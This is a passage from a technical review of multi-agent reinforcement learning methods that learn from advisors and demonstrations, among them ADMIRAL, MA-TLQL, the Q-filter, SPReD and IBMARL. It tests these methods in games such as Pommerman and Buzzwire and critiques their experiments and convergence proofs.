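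Measuring an advisor also takes many games. In the video game Pommerman, where players move around a grid and try to kill each other with bombs, one evaluation run took 100,000 games. Measuring one advisor and the random baseline once each therefore takes 200,000 games, while the main training runs took 50,000. Subramanian and colleagues describe the measurement as optional, and a rough guess at the trust level seems better when experience is scarce.

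A separate evaluation is clearly useful in one situation, when an advisor improves during training. One experiment compared a fixed advisor with an adaptive one that tracked how many bombs the opponent laid, then played cautiously against aggressive opponents and aggressively against cautious ones. For about 5,000 games the adaptive advisor had too little information and gave nearly random advice, but by the end of 100,000 games it had led to better results than the fixed one. A learner that judged both advisors on early performance would probably have dropped the adaptive one.

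### Is live advice better than recordings?

The main evidence comes from one-against-one Pommerman, where the reward is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss or draw. ADMIRAL-DM took advice from a rule-based player that comes with the game. Its trust in the advisor started at 0.8 and fell to 0.01 over 50,000 training games. It trained against three other methods in turn: DQfD, plain deep Q-learning without demonstrations (DQN), and CHAT, a single-agent method that relies more on an advisor when the advisor's recommendations are consistent. The trained agents then played 10,000 games without learning, exploration or advice. Over 30 repetitions, ADMIRAL-DM won more games on average than each of its opponents.

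Subramanian and colleagues attribute DQfD's loss partly to its reliance on data collected before it met its opponent. That may be right, but other factors could also have contributed. ADMIRAL-DM's value estimates take the opponent's action as an input, whereas DQfD treats the opponent as part of the environment. CHAT has the same disadvantage, and it also lost even though it consulted the same advisor during training. DQfD also had only 50,000 pretraining updates, compared with 750,000 in the original Atari experiments.

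The amount of advice may also have differed. DQfD's demonstration buffer had room for a million steps. ADMIRAL-DM followed its advisor on about 40% of its steps over 50,000 games, which comes to about a million pieces of advice if games last 50 steps on average, and games could last up to 800. A fair test would compare live and recorded advice using the same learner, the same advisor and the same number of actions. The ADMIRAL experiments don't include such a test.

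The evidence that advice helps is stronger, because these comparisons used the same learner with and without advice. ADMIRAL-DM played 100,000 games against another learning agent, and its trust in the advisor fell to zero halfway through. The researchers varied the advisor and the initial trust, including a trust of zero. When the advisor was the complete rule-based player, more trust gave better results. An advisor that only avoided danger and collected power-ups helped almost as much at a trust of 0.7 as at 0.9. An advisor that could only collect power-ups was still considerably better than none, but trusting it more brought no further gain.

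With a random advisor, ADMIRAL-DM lost its early games and recovered once the advice faded. Recovery took longer at higher levels of trust in the advisor. In the worst case, its cumulative reward was still below its opponent's after 300,000 games, though it may have been winning by then, since the total includes the early losses. In a harder version with two teams of two, good advisors helped more and recovery from the random one took longer. The trust levels derived from ADMIRAL-AE were the best or close to the best in both versions.

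However, random advice is a fairly mild kind of bad advice. As in the worked example at the start of this report, an advisor that always makes the same mistake would do more harm, but these experiments didn't include one.

ADMIRAL-DM also outperformed its advisor in Pursuit, a cooperative game in which eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets. The advisor was a DQN policy trained for 1,000 games, and ADMIRAL-DM then trained for another 1,000 with its help. The result shows that agents can improve on the advice, but the DQN baseline had half as much total training. The same caveat applies to Waterworld, a continuous task in which the actor-critic version beat the trained PPO policy that advised it.

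### Several advisors who disagree

Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single level of trust with a judgement for each state. Their method, MA-TLQL (multi-agent two-level Q-learning), lets an agent consult several advisors. One table, the high-level one, holds the value of each advisor $d$, and the other holds the value of each action $a_j$. In both, $\mathbf{a}_{-j}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents:

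$$Q^{\text{high}}(s,\mathbf{a}_{-j},d) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{\text{high}}(s,\mathbf{a}_{-j},d) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma\, Q^{\text{high}}(s',\mathbf{a}'_{-j},d)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{low}}(s,\mathbf{a}_{-j},a_j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{\text{low}}(s,\mathbf{a}_{-j},a_j) + \alpha\left[r_j + \gamma \max_{a'_j} Q^{\text{low}}(s',\mathbf{a}'_{-j},a'_j)\right]$$

The first estimates how well the agent would do if it kept following advisor $d$. The second is ordinary Q-learning with joint actions. As in ADMIRAL-DM, the agent uses advice with a probability that falls over time. Here the probability starts at 1 and reaches zero at the end of training.

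Keeping the two tables apart corrects a fault in TLQL, the single-agent method that MA-TLQL builds on. TLQL values an advisor by its next action alone and assumes that the agent's own policy takes over afterwards. Early in training that policy is poor, so the estimate isn't a reliable measure of the advisor. In a worked example on a small grid, two moves to the right reach a goal that gives a reward of 1, and any move down gives a reward of -1. One advisor always recommends right, and the other picks between right and down at random. After five updates, TLQL gives both advisors the same value in the starting state, 0.0171. MA-TLQL gives the random advisor a lower value, 0.0072, because that advisor has already led the agent into a loss one step later.

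When advisors disagree, each recommended action gets a vote:

$$V(a) = \max_{d \in D_a} Q^{\text{high}}_d + \frac{1}{\mu(s)} \sum_{\text{other } d \in D_a} Q^{\text{high}}_d$$

$D_a$ is the set of advisors that recommend $a$, and $\mu(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited the state. Suppose one advisor with a value of 5 recommends left, and two advisors with a value of 3 each recommend right. On the first visit, right wins by 6 to 5. On the second visit, right's score falls to 3 + 3/2 = 4.5, so left wins. The agent follows the majority while its estimates are unreliable, and follows the best advisor once it knows more.

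The rule can penalise agreement between advisors when their values are negative, as they may well be early on in a game that the agent mostly loses. If one advisor with a value of −5 recommends left and two with values of −3 each recommend right, left gets −5 on the first visit and right gets −6, even though the advisors recommending right are better. The shift towards the best advisor also depends on states recurring. A Pommerman state has about 200 elements and every game starts on a new board, so the agent probably visits most exact states only once.

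MA-TLAC, the actor-critic version, uses two actors instead of votes. One picks an advisor and the other picks actions, and each has its own critic.

Subramanian and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with four advisors, and repeated each experiment 30 times. Five used Pommerman, where agents trained for 50,000 games and then played 1,000 without advice. "Specialist" advisors each knew one skill, such as escaping or blasting through walls, and gave more or less random advice in other situations. The table compares MA-TLQL with the best of the other methods and with the advisors themselves.

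| Game | Advisors | Against other methods | Against the advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Ranked, from complete strategy to random | Better (p < 0.01) | Above the best, but not significantly (p < 0.11) |
| One against one | Specialists, all skills covered | Better (p < 0.02) | Above their average (p < 0.05) |
| One against one | Ranked, some skills missing | Better (p < 0.02) | Above the best (p < 0.05) |
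| One against one | Specialists, some skills missing | Better (p < 0.04) | Better (p < 0.05) |
| Two against two | Ranked, from complete strategy to random | Better (p < 0.04) | Above their average (p < 0.03), no better than the best |

In the experiments with ranked advisors, MA-TLQL significantly outperformed the best advisor only when that advisor lacked some of the skills needed to win. When an advisor already has a complete strategy, the method's main achievement is identifying that advisor. MA-TLQL followed the best advisor more often, and the random one less often, than TLQL and ADMIRAL-DM did. The experiments with specialist advisors are better evidence that it can combine advice, because no single specialist could teach the whole game.

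ADMIRAL-DM was at a disadvantage in these comparisons. It is built for one advisor, so the researchers had it choose at random among the four recommendations, with more weight on actions that several advisors supported. They could instead have evaluated each advisor with ADMIRAL-AE and used only the best, as the earlier paper recommends, though this would have required more games.

In Pursuit, the four advisors were DQN policies trained for 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 episodes. MA-TLQL trained for 2,000 episodes and did better than the other methods over 100 test episodes (p < 0.03). In Predator-Prey, eight predators chased eight prey that were also learning, and the predators had to act on local observations after training. The advisors had trained for between 1,000 and 12,000 episodes, and MA-TLAC trained for 12,000. MA-TLAC caught more prey over 100 test episodes than the methods it was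 compared with (p < 0.03), but the comparison did not include ADMIRAL-DM(AC), which can also act on local observations. In both games, the strongest advisor had trained for as long as the learner, and the learning curves do not include the advisor's training.

Letting the advisors keep learning improved the results in both games (p < 0.04 and p < 0.03). This is an advantage of live advice, since a recording can't learn. But the extra training also made the advisors better players, which may matter more than any adaptation to the other agents.

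Another test in Pursuit added advisors one at a time. With the first, MA-TLQL did better than with no advice, but not significantly (p < 0.06). Neither the second (p < 0.1) nor the third (p < 0.09) brought a significant improvement, but the fourth did (p < 0.04). Each new advisor had trained for longer than the one before, so the test can't separate the benefit of having more advisors from the benefit of having a better one.

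The ablation is more informative about why MA-TLQL works. Subramanian and colleagues added each of their three changes to TLQL separately: joint actions in the tables, voting, and the separate valuation of advisors. With ranked advisors, all three helped, and valuing advisors separately helped most. With specialists, voting made little difference, presumably because advisors with different skills rarely agree. The complete method was best in both settings (p < 0.05 and p < 0.03). The gain from joint actions is unrelated to advice, though, and most of the rival methods don't use joint actions, so some of MA-TLQL's lead comes from accounting for the opponent's actions.

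### What the convergence proofs cover

Both algorithms come with a proof that the agents' values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. The proofs rely on standard conditions, such as trying every action in every state again and again, and on an assumption about stage games. A stage game is a single state treated as a one-off game, with the agents' current values as the payoffs. In every stage game, the equilibrium has to be either a global optimum, where each agent gets its highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, where an agent is never worse off if the others depart from the equilibrium.

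Ordinary conflicts of interest violate this assumption. Suppose two drivers meet where lanes merge. Going first is worth 2, going second is worth 1, and both get 0 if they both go or both wait. When one goes and the other waits, the outcome isn't a global optimum, because the waiting driver would prefer to go first. It isn't a saddle point either, because the first driver would drop from 2 to 0 if the other also went. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that almost no practical game satisfies the version of the assumption behind the original 2003 convergence result. Their own version is weaker because agents no longer have to compute an equilibrium for each update, but the merging game still violates it. Even so, they report that learning converges in practice.

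Even where the assumption holds, the agents may still reach a bad outcome. In the Stag Hunt, it is a global optimum for both agents to hunt stag and a saddle point for both to hunt hare. The proofs don't establish which of the two the agents will reach.

The theoretical results also don't show whether advice helps. The proof for ADMIRAL-DM requires only that the advisor's influence fades, so it holds for a good advisor, a hostile one or none at all. The theorem for ADMIRAL-AE guarantees values within a bounded distance of an equilibrium, where the distance depends on the advisor. This doesn't show that the advice helps, because any set of policies is within some distance of an equilibrium when rewards are bounded.

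MA-TLQL has a bound on training time as well. Its proof divides training into rounds, the first of which begins at a time

$$\tau_0 = \Theta\left(\left(\frac{L^{1+3\omega}\, Q_{\max}^2 \,\ln\!\big(|S|\, k^N Q_{\max}\, m / (\delta\beta\varepsilon)\big)}{\beta^2 \varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\omega}\right)$$

The aim is to bring the values within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$. There are $N$ agents with $k$ actions each and $|S|$ states. $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $m$ is the number of rounds, and $\beta$ is $(1-\gamma)/2$. The exponent $\omega$, between 1/2 and 1, sets how quickly the learning rate falls. The covering time $L$ is the number of steps within which the agents are sure to try every joint action in every state.

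The advisors appear in this formula only through $L$, and good advice can easily make $L$ larger. If two agents with five actions each act at random, each joint action comes up in a state once in 25 visits on average. If each agent instead follows its advisor 80% of the time and acts at random otherwise, a joint action that neither advisor recommends comes up once in 625. Good advice saves time by keeping agents away from useless actions, but the bound still requires them to try those actions.

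Subramanian and colleagues' proof doesn't support their conclusion that the number of steps grows less than linearly with the number of agents. The logarithm grows in proportion to $N$, and the power $1/\omega$ is greater than 1, so $\tau_0$ alone grows faster than linearly. $L$ grows much faster than $\tau_0$ because it can't be smaller than the number of joint actions, which is 390,625 in every state for eight pursuers with five actions each.

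### When advice is limited

None of these experiments accounts for the effort of giving advice. In the main Pommerman test, ADMIRAL-DM could follow its advisor as many as 16 million times in one training run. A person answering one question a second would need about six months without a break to give that much advice. MA-TLQL needs even more, since a vote requires a recommendation from every advisor. The number of requests hardly matters when the advisor is a rule-based program, but it has to be limited when the advisor is a person or a large language model.

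Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor studied this problem for single agents in 2013. In their framework, a trained teacher watches a student and may give advice only a fixed number of times. One of their rules is to save it for important states, with importance defined by the teacher's own action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In an empty corridor, every action might be worth about 0.5, so importance is near zero and advice would be wasted. Next to a bomb, one action might be worth 0.5 and another −1, so importance is 1.5. The teacher advises when importance exceeds a threshold, until the budget runs out. Under a stricter rule, the teacher also checks what the student intends to do and advises only if it would be a mistake.

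The calculation is less reliable with several learners because the teacher's values reflect the teammates it trained with. For example, a doorway that was harmless with competent teammates may be the most important place on the map with beginners. Subramanian and colleagues also note that nearly all work in this framework assumes a teacher with at least moderate skill.

Agents can also advise each other, without an outside expert. In 2017, Felipe Leno da Silva and colleagues proposed a scheme in which agents that are all still learning ask for help in states they have rarely visited, and answer when they know the state better than the agent asking. Budgets limit both asking and answering. Later methods, including LeCTR (2019) and HMAT (2020), train agents to teach by rewarding them when a teammate's learning improves.

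Peer advice suits cooperative games, since a competitor has a reason to mislead. Subramanian and colleagues left LeCTR and HMAT out of their comparisons because both are limited to two cooperating agents, so there is no direct evidence here on whether an outside advisor beats a good peer. When agents are interchangeable, it is simpler to train one shared network on all the agents' experience, as the ADMIRAL experiments did in Pursuit. Peer advice makes more sense when agents have different roles or can't share a network.

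Newer systems tend to use advice when the learner is uncertain, as PRIMAL3 does with its planner and Kumar's experiment did with a language model. However, the learner's uncertainty doesn't measure how much a decision matters. A robot may be uncertain which of two equally short aisles to take, where advice would not help, and then confidently enter a blocked aisle without asking.

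## Using value estimates to decide when to imitate

Few demonstrators are equally good in every situation. A scripted controller may steer a team well across open ground but badly through a narrow corridor. Agents that learn from it will probably surpass it in the corridor first. They should then stop copying it there but keep copying it on open ground.

A fixed schedule can't make this distinction. Lee and Lee's method lowers the share of demonstrations at the same rate for all states, and the pretraining method of Qiu and colleagues stops using demonstrations once the agents start to act. Ending imitation too early removes help in states where the agents still need it, while ending it too late holds them back in states where they already do better than the demonstrations.

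An agent can use a critic to decide in each state whether to imitate the demonstrator. The critic estimates the values of the demonstrator's action and the agent's own, and the agent imitates only where the demonstrator's action has the higher estimate.

### The Q-filter

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, introduced this rule, known as the Q-filter, for a single simulated robot arm. The arm's policy $\pi$ learns from reward and also minimises a filtered cloning loss on recorded demonstrations:

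$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \; \mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the demonstrated action in state $s_i$. The last factor is 1 if the critic's value estimate is higher for that action than for the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. If the demonstrated action has a value of 5 and the policy's action a value of 4, the loss moves the policy towards the demonstration. Once the policy's action has a value of 5.2, the loss for that state is zero. Without the filter, the loss would keep pulling the policy towards the demonstrations and prevent it from becoming much better than they are.

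With 100 human demonstrations, the arm learned to stack three blocks in 99% of attempts, although it received a reward only when every block was in place. Cloning alone succeeded in 1% of attempts, as did cloning followed by reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the filter but kept the cloning loss, the arm took longer to learn this task. With more blocks, the filter had mixed effects. Nair and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mattered less in these tests because the arm received a reward for each block it placed. These tests also had only one or two training runs per method.

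The Q-filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and early in training it does so on unreliable estimates. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, replaced the decision with a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, SPReD, trains several critics, called an ensemble, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. One version uses the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better:

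$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Q}_d - \bar{Q}_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\pi^2}}\right)$$

Here, $\bar{Q}_d$ and $\bar{Q}_\pi$ are the critics' average estimates for the demonstrated action and the policy's action, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the standard deviations of those estimates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the average estimate is 0.1 higher for the demonstrated action, and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. The Q-filter would give imitation full weight, while SPReD would give it a weight of 0.58. If the difference were 1, SPReD's weight would be 0.98.

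A second version of SPReD bases the weight on how much higher the demonstrated action's estimated value is than that of the policy's own action. With it, a robot stacked two blocks in 92% of attempts after 10 million steps, compared with 5% for the Q-filter. Some of that gain came from having more critics, since a Q-filter that averaged over an ensemble reached 14%. In a task where a robot hand turns a block, the ensemble Q-filter did slightly better than this version, at 86% against 83%.

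Such rules fail if the critic ranks the actions wrongly. Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, studied a simulation of cancer treatment in which a single agent chooses drug doses. A policy cloned from a near-optimal controller cured the simulated patient in all 30 test runs. After fine-tuning with an actor-critic method, it cured none. Along the controller's successful course of treatment, the critic rated the fine-tuned policy's dose above the controller's in 96% of states. A Q-filter with this critic would have switched imitation off in those states. Unconditional imitation, through a constant cloning penalty, didn't prevent the collapse either at any of the three strengths tested.

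One possible reason is that this kind of critic estimates an action's value assuming the agent then follows its own policy. For example, the right dose of a drug today achieves little if every later dose is wrong, so the critic may give it a low value even though the full course works. A similar problem also arises in teams, because one agent's good action may be worth little until its teammates do their part.

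### Early versions for teams

Peng, Xing and Pang (2019), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Policy Gradients with Sub-optimal Demonstration*, took the demonstrator's later actions into account. They value a joint action $A$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s, A) = \max\left(Q^\theta(s, A),\, Q^D(s, A)\right)$$

$Q^\theta$ is the result if the team takes $A$ and then follows its learned policy, and $Q^D$ is the result if it takes $A$ and then follows the demonstrator. A simulator obtains each value by playing the game to the end. A search then improves the demonstrator's joint action one agent at a time, as in the 2020 method of Peng, Xing and Cao. The policy learns to favour actions that score well when the teammates keep to the joint action found by this search.

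In simulated StarCraft battles with 24 units against 30, a script that attacked the closest enemy won 12% of the time, while the policy that learned from it won 76%. The win rate was 67% with $Q^D$ alone and 0% with $Q^\theta$ alone, so even a poor demonstrator was far more useful for judging actions than an untrained policy.

The learned policies also corrected specific faults. In battles of 30 against 30, a script that attacked the weakest enemy wasted 43% of its attacks, mostly because too many units fired at the same target, while the learned policy wasted 6%. But like the 2020 method, this one needs a simulator that can restart from any state and a lot of simulated experience.

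*Sub-optimal Policy Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Flocking Control* (Qiu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) applies the Q-filter to a team of agents. The demonstrator is a hand-written controller that can give an action for any observation, so the agents can imitate it in the states they reach, not only in recorded ones. Critic training also uses the controller's next action as an alternative to the agent's own. The method, SPA-MARL, learned faster than MADDPG and outperformed the controller.

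As printed, its filter compares the value when every agent follows the controller with the value when only one agent switches to its learned action, so teammates' poor actions can make the controller look better than it is. A more serious limit for sparse-reward tasks is that the controller never acts during training. The flocking agents could explore on their own because they got a reward for each step towards the target. On a task like Balance, agents would have almost nothing to learn from.

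### Letting the imitation policy act

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, gave the imitation policy a more active role. Their single-agent method, IBRL, clones a policy $\mu$ from demonstrations and freezes it. At every step, $\mu$ and the learning policy $\pi$ each propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimated value. The critic's learning target $y$ uses the same choice one step later:

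$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \{\mu(s'),\, \pi(s')\}} Q'(s', a')$$

Here $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The critic estimates how well the agent can do if it takes the better proposal at every step. This should reduce the problem suggested by the dosing example, since a good action keeps its value as long as the imitation policy can follow it with other good actions.

In tests with simulated robot arms, removing the imitation policy from either the choice of action or the learning target made IBRL perform worse, and removing it from the learning target did more harm. On a real robot that had to hang a cloth on a hook, IBRL succeeded in 85% of 20 trials after 30,000 steps. The cloned policy succeeded in 65%, and the better of two other methods that combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning succeeded in 35%.

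Always taking the higher-rated action can make a mistake permanent. If the best action's initial value estimate is too low, the agent never tries it and so never learns how good it is. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested a softer version, which chooses between the proposals at random but with a higher probability of picking the higher-rated one.

A trained IBRL agent still needs its critic and imitation policy, because it uses the critic to choose between the imitation policy's action and the RL policy's action at each step. In a team with a central critic, the agents would therefore have to keep communicating after training.

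### IBMARL: a separate choice for each agent

Zhang and colleagues extended IBRL to teams in a method called IBMARL, and added a way for the agents to act alone after training. Each agent has a frozen imitation policy trained with R2BC, the procedure of Mattson and colleagues in which a demonstrator controls one agent at a time. The recordings also go into the replay buffer. At every environment step, the algorithm chooses a joint action as follows:

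1. Each agent $i$ gets two proposals based on its own observation, $a_i^{\text{IL}}$ from its imitation policy and $a_i^{\text{RL}}$ from its learning policy. Both include a little random noise.
2. The algorithm forms all $2^N$ combinations of the $N$ agents' proposals as candidates.
3. Each agent has three critics that take in all observations and actions. The algorithm picks two of the three at random, uses the lower estimate for each agent, and adds up the results:

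$$\text{score}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k \in K} Q_i^k(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a})$$

4. It draws one candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is 0.05, and the team carries it out.

In the formula, $\mathbf{o}$ contains all observations, $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action and $K$ is the chosen pair of critics. The critics then learn from a target that makes the same choice at the next observations $\mathbf{o}'$, this time without noise in the proposals:

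$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{k \in K} Q_i^k(\mathbf{o}', \mathbf{a}')$$

Here $\mathbf{a}'$ is the chosen joint action. As in IBRL, the critics estimate the value of a team that can always fall back on imitation, but each agent can do so separately.

Suppose two agents are moving a ball through the Buzzwire corridor. The numbers below are invented, and each pair shows the estimates from the two chosen critics.

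| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's critics | Agent 2's critics | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.61 | 22% |
| Imitation | Learned | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Learned | Imitation | 0.28, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.51 | 3% |
| Learned | Learned | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.41 | 0.59 | 15% |

The most likely choice is for agent 1 to imitate while agent 2 uses its learned action. This option would not exist if both agents had to use the same kind of policy. The last row shows why the algorithm takes the lower estimate. One critic gives the two learned actions a much higher value than the other critic does, and averaging the estimates would give that row the highest score.

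The scores also help with shared rewards, which don't show whether an agent's own action contributed. The first two rows differ only in agent 2's action, so the critics estimate that its learned action is worth 0.05 more to the team. But the critics learn these differences from the team's experience, so their estimates may be badly wrong early in training.

### Training agents to act without the critics

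If the team often carries out imitation actions, the critics learn that those actions are valuable, but the learning policies may not catch up. Their usual update moves each action a small distance in the direction that raises its estimated value. It can miss a much better imitation action that lies far away. IBMARL therefore adds a penalty to the policies' loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{o}, \pi(\mathbf{o}))\right] + \alpha \hat{Q}\, \mathbb{E}\left[g(\mathbf{o})\, \lVert \pi(\mathbf{o}) - \mu(\mathbf{o}) \rVert^2\right]$$

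$Q_{\text{tot}}$ adds up one critic's estimate for each agent, and $\pi(\mathbf{o})$ and $\mu(\mathbf{o})$ are the team's learned and imitation actions. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.4, and $\hat{Q}$ is the average size of $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so that the penalty suits tasks with large or small rewards. The gate $g$ turns the penalty up or down in each state:

$$g(\mathbf{o}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{score}(\mu(\mathbf{o})) - \text{score}(\pi(\mathbf{o}))}{\beta_g}\right)$$

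The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_g$ controls how sharply the gate responds. In the example, two imitation actions score 0.61 and two learned actions score 0.59. With $\beta_g$ at 0.05 and noise ignored, the gate is 0.60. If the score of the learned actions rises to 0.76, the gate falls to 0.05. The gate is a softer Q-filter, and like SPA-MARL's filter, it works in states that the agents visit themselves.

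Zhang and colleagues write that the penalty never pulls a policy towards an action the critics rate as worse. This isn't quite true when the best candidate is a mixture, because the gate compares only the two unmixed candidates and applies to the whole team. In the example, the critics rate agent 2's learned action higher, but the penalty still pulls agent 2 towards imitation. A separate gate for each agent might avoid this.

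### Results on four simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared IBMARL with three methods. The first mixes demonstrations into each training batch and reduces their share from 50% to zero. The second adds a cloning penalty on recorded states and phases it out on a schedule. The third, MADDPG, uses no demonstrations. The demonstrators were trained or scripted policies, and the one for Transport delivered the package in only 28% of episodes.

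The table shows the average final return across five training runs. All trained agents act without critics. On Navigation and Buzzwire, agents lose a point for each step outside the goal region, so numbers closer to zero are better. The Balance figures are success rates. On Transport, agents earn more the closer they push the package to its goal.

| Policy | Navigation | Buzzwire | Balance | Transport |
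|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 37% | 37.2 |
| Imitation policy | −48.7 | −137.5 | 29% | 15.7 |
| MADDPG | −43.9 | −194.6 | 0.1% | −0.05 |
| Replayed demonstrations | −19.6 | −85.9 | 0% | −0.06 |
| Scheduled penalty | −35.0 | −111.2 | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 42% | 21.3 |

On Navigation, IBMARL passed the imitation policy after a median of 47,000 steps, compared with 122,000 for replay and 198,000 for the scheduled penalty. On Buzzwire, it took 104,000 steps, while the other two methods that used demonstrations each took 296,000. On Balance and Transport, IBMARL passed the imitation policy after 2.33 million and 2.63 million steps, respectively, while the other methods learned essentially nothing.

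This is likely because IBMARL lets the imitation policy act. On Balance, that policy succeeds 29% of the time, so the critics regularly train on successful lifts in situations that the learning team gets into. Replay provides recorded successes, but agents that can't yet coordinate drop the package before they can reproduce one.

The comparison was uneven, though, because IBMARL had three critics per agent and the other methods had one. In the SPReD experiments, an ensemble alone raised the Q-filter's success rate on some tasks, so the extra critics may account for part of IBMARL's lead on Navigation and Buzzwire. They are less likely to explain its lead on Balance and Transport, where the other methods hardly ever received a reward.

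On Buzzwire, IBMARL also took only imitation actions during a warm-up period before learning began. The replay and penalty methods stayed near the lowest possible return for their first 150,000 to 200,000 steps. Some of them might have caught up if they had started with experience collected by the same imitation policy.

The scheduled penalty is also a weak substitute for the Q-filter. When Hu and colleagues compared IBRL with a similar method that used the critic to adjust its penalty, the two did about equally well on four simpler robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not include an adaptive penalty, SPA-MARL, or PegMARL, although they describe PegMARL as the most relevant earlier work.

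IBMARL's final policies did better than their demonstrators on Buzzwire and Balance. The Buzzwire lead of 2.3 points is within the uncertainty of the two averages. The Balance result is stronger evidence that agents can surpass their demonstrator. All five Balance runs reached the demonstrator's level within about 3.2 million steps. But a weak demonstrator can still slow learning. On Transport, IBMARL ended with 57% of the demonstrator's return.

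### What the penalty and the separate choices contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of IBMARL, one without the gated penalty and one without mixing. Without mixing, the whole team must follow either its imitation policies or its learning policies. In the rows marked "critics choose", the critics still choose between the proposals during the test.

| Version | Navigation | Buzzwire | Balance | Transport |
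|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 42.3% | 21.3 |
| IBMARL, critics choose | −21.4 | −68.8 | 42.5% | 22.7 |
| No penalty | −19.4 | −111.6 | 33.3% | 17.3 |
| No penalty, critics choose | −19.8 | −81.6 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| No mixing | −21.5 | −71.2 | 42.2% | 15.3 |

The penalty made no clear difference on Navigation, but it helped on the other three tasks. Without the penalty on Buzzwire, the team did much better when the critics selected actions than when the agents acted without them. The critics kept selecting imitation actions in the corridor, and the learning policies never fully learned them. The penalty eliminated this gap. On Balance and Transport, it improved the team's results even when the critics selected actions, presumably because better learning policies also proposed better actions.

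Mixing mattered only on Transport, where the team finished at about the level of the imitation policy without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation on Transport is often right for some agents and wrong for others, whereas on Balance the agents have to lift together, so imitation tends to be right or wrong for all of them. This fits the results, but the ablation doesn't test it directly. IBMARL's performance also fell most on Transport when the critics were removed after training. The team-wide gate may be partly responsible, since mixed choices were most useful there.

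These tests are fairer than the comparison with other methods because all versions had the same kind of critics. They leave out a version in which the agents keep the gated penalty but the imitation policies never act, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from better exploration and how much from choosing carefully when to imitate.

### Learning from a human demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues repeated the Buzzwire experiment with a person using a gamepad to steer one agent at a time. The person provided 24 episodes, twice as many as the script had, and 13 were successful. The imitation policy trained on these episodes had a return of −143.4, slightly worse than the −137.5 of the policy trained on the script's episodes.

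| Method | Average steps to pass the imitation policy | Final return | Final return with scripted demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBMARL | 123,000 | −87.7 | −68.9 |
| Replayed demonstrations | 286,000 (one run never did) | −132.9 | −85.9 |
| Scheduled penalty | 296,000 | −109.4 | −111.2 |

IBMARL was again more than twice as fast as the other methods. Replay's performance dropped the most with the human data, possibly because it kept training on inconsistent recordings. The scheduled penalty did about as well as before, so human demonstrations didn't lower every method's final return, as the paper suggests.

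IBMARL lost almost 19 points of final return even though the two imitation policies were only 6 points apart, so an imitation policy's average return may be a poor guide to how much it will help. A policy that fails at one bend in the corridor could have a decent average and still give the agents no help where they need it.

The only human demonstrator was one of the researchers, who knew the task and the method. All five training runs used the same 24 episodes, so the variation between runs doesn't show how much results would differ with another person, or with the same person on another day. The whole experiment took place in simulation, without the sensor errors and delays of real robots.

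### Larger teams

None of the tasks had more than three agents. Each additional agent doubles the number of candidates, so ten agents have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. The critics have to score these candidates for every choice of action, and again for every transition in a training batch, because the learning target involves the same choice. With ten agents, two critics per agent and batches of 1,024 transitions, that is about 21 million estimates per batch.

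Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring a random subset of candidates or going through the agents one at a time. Song and Yang's Sim2O already searches in a similar way. However, a one-at-a-time search can miss good joint actions on tasks like Balance. If all three agents start with poor learned actions, switching only one to imitation may tip the beam and lower the score, even though switching all three would raise it. Starting the search from both unmixed candidates would at least keep the full imitation option available, but would take roughly twice the computation.

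## Starting self-play from human games

In self-play, an agent in a competitive game practises against present or past copies of itself. The opponents improve along with the agent, so the games stay challenging. Popular games have large archives of human play, and an agent can clone a policy from them before self-play begins.

### Why human habits matter little in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one number describes the outcome for both players. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected reward when the players follow policies $x$ and $y$. The second player's expected reward is then $-u(x,y)$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games

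$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

as long as the policies may choose actions at random. The number $v$ is the value of the game. The first player has a policy that earns at least $v$ on average against every opponent, and the second has one that never lets the first earn more. Together, these policies form a Nash equilibrium.

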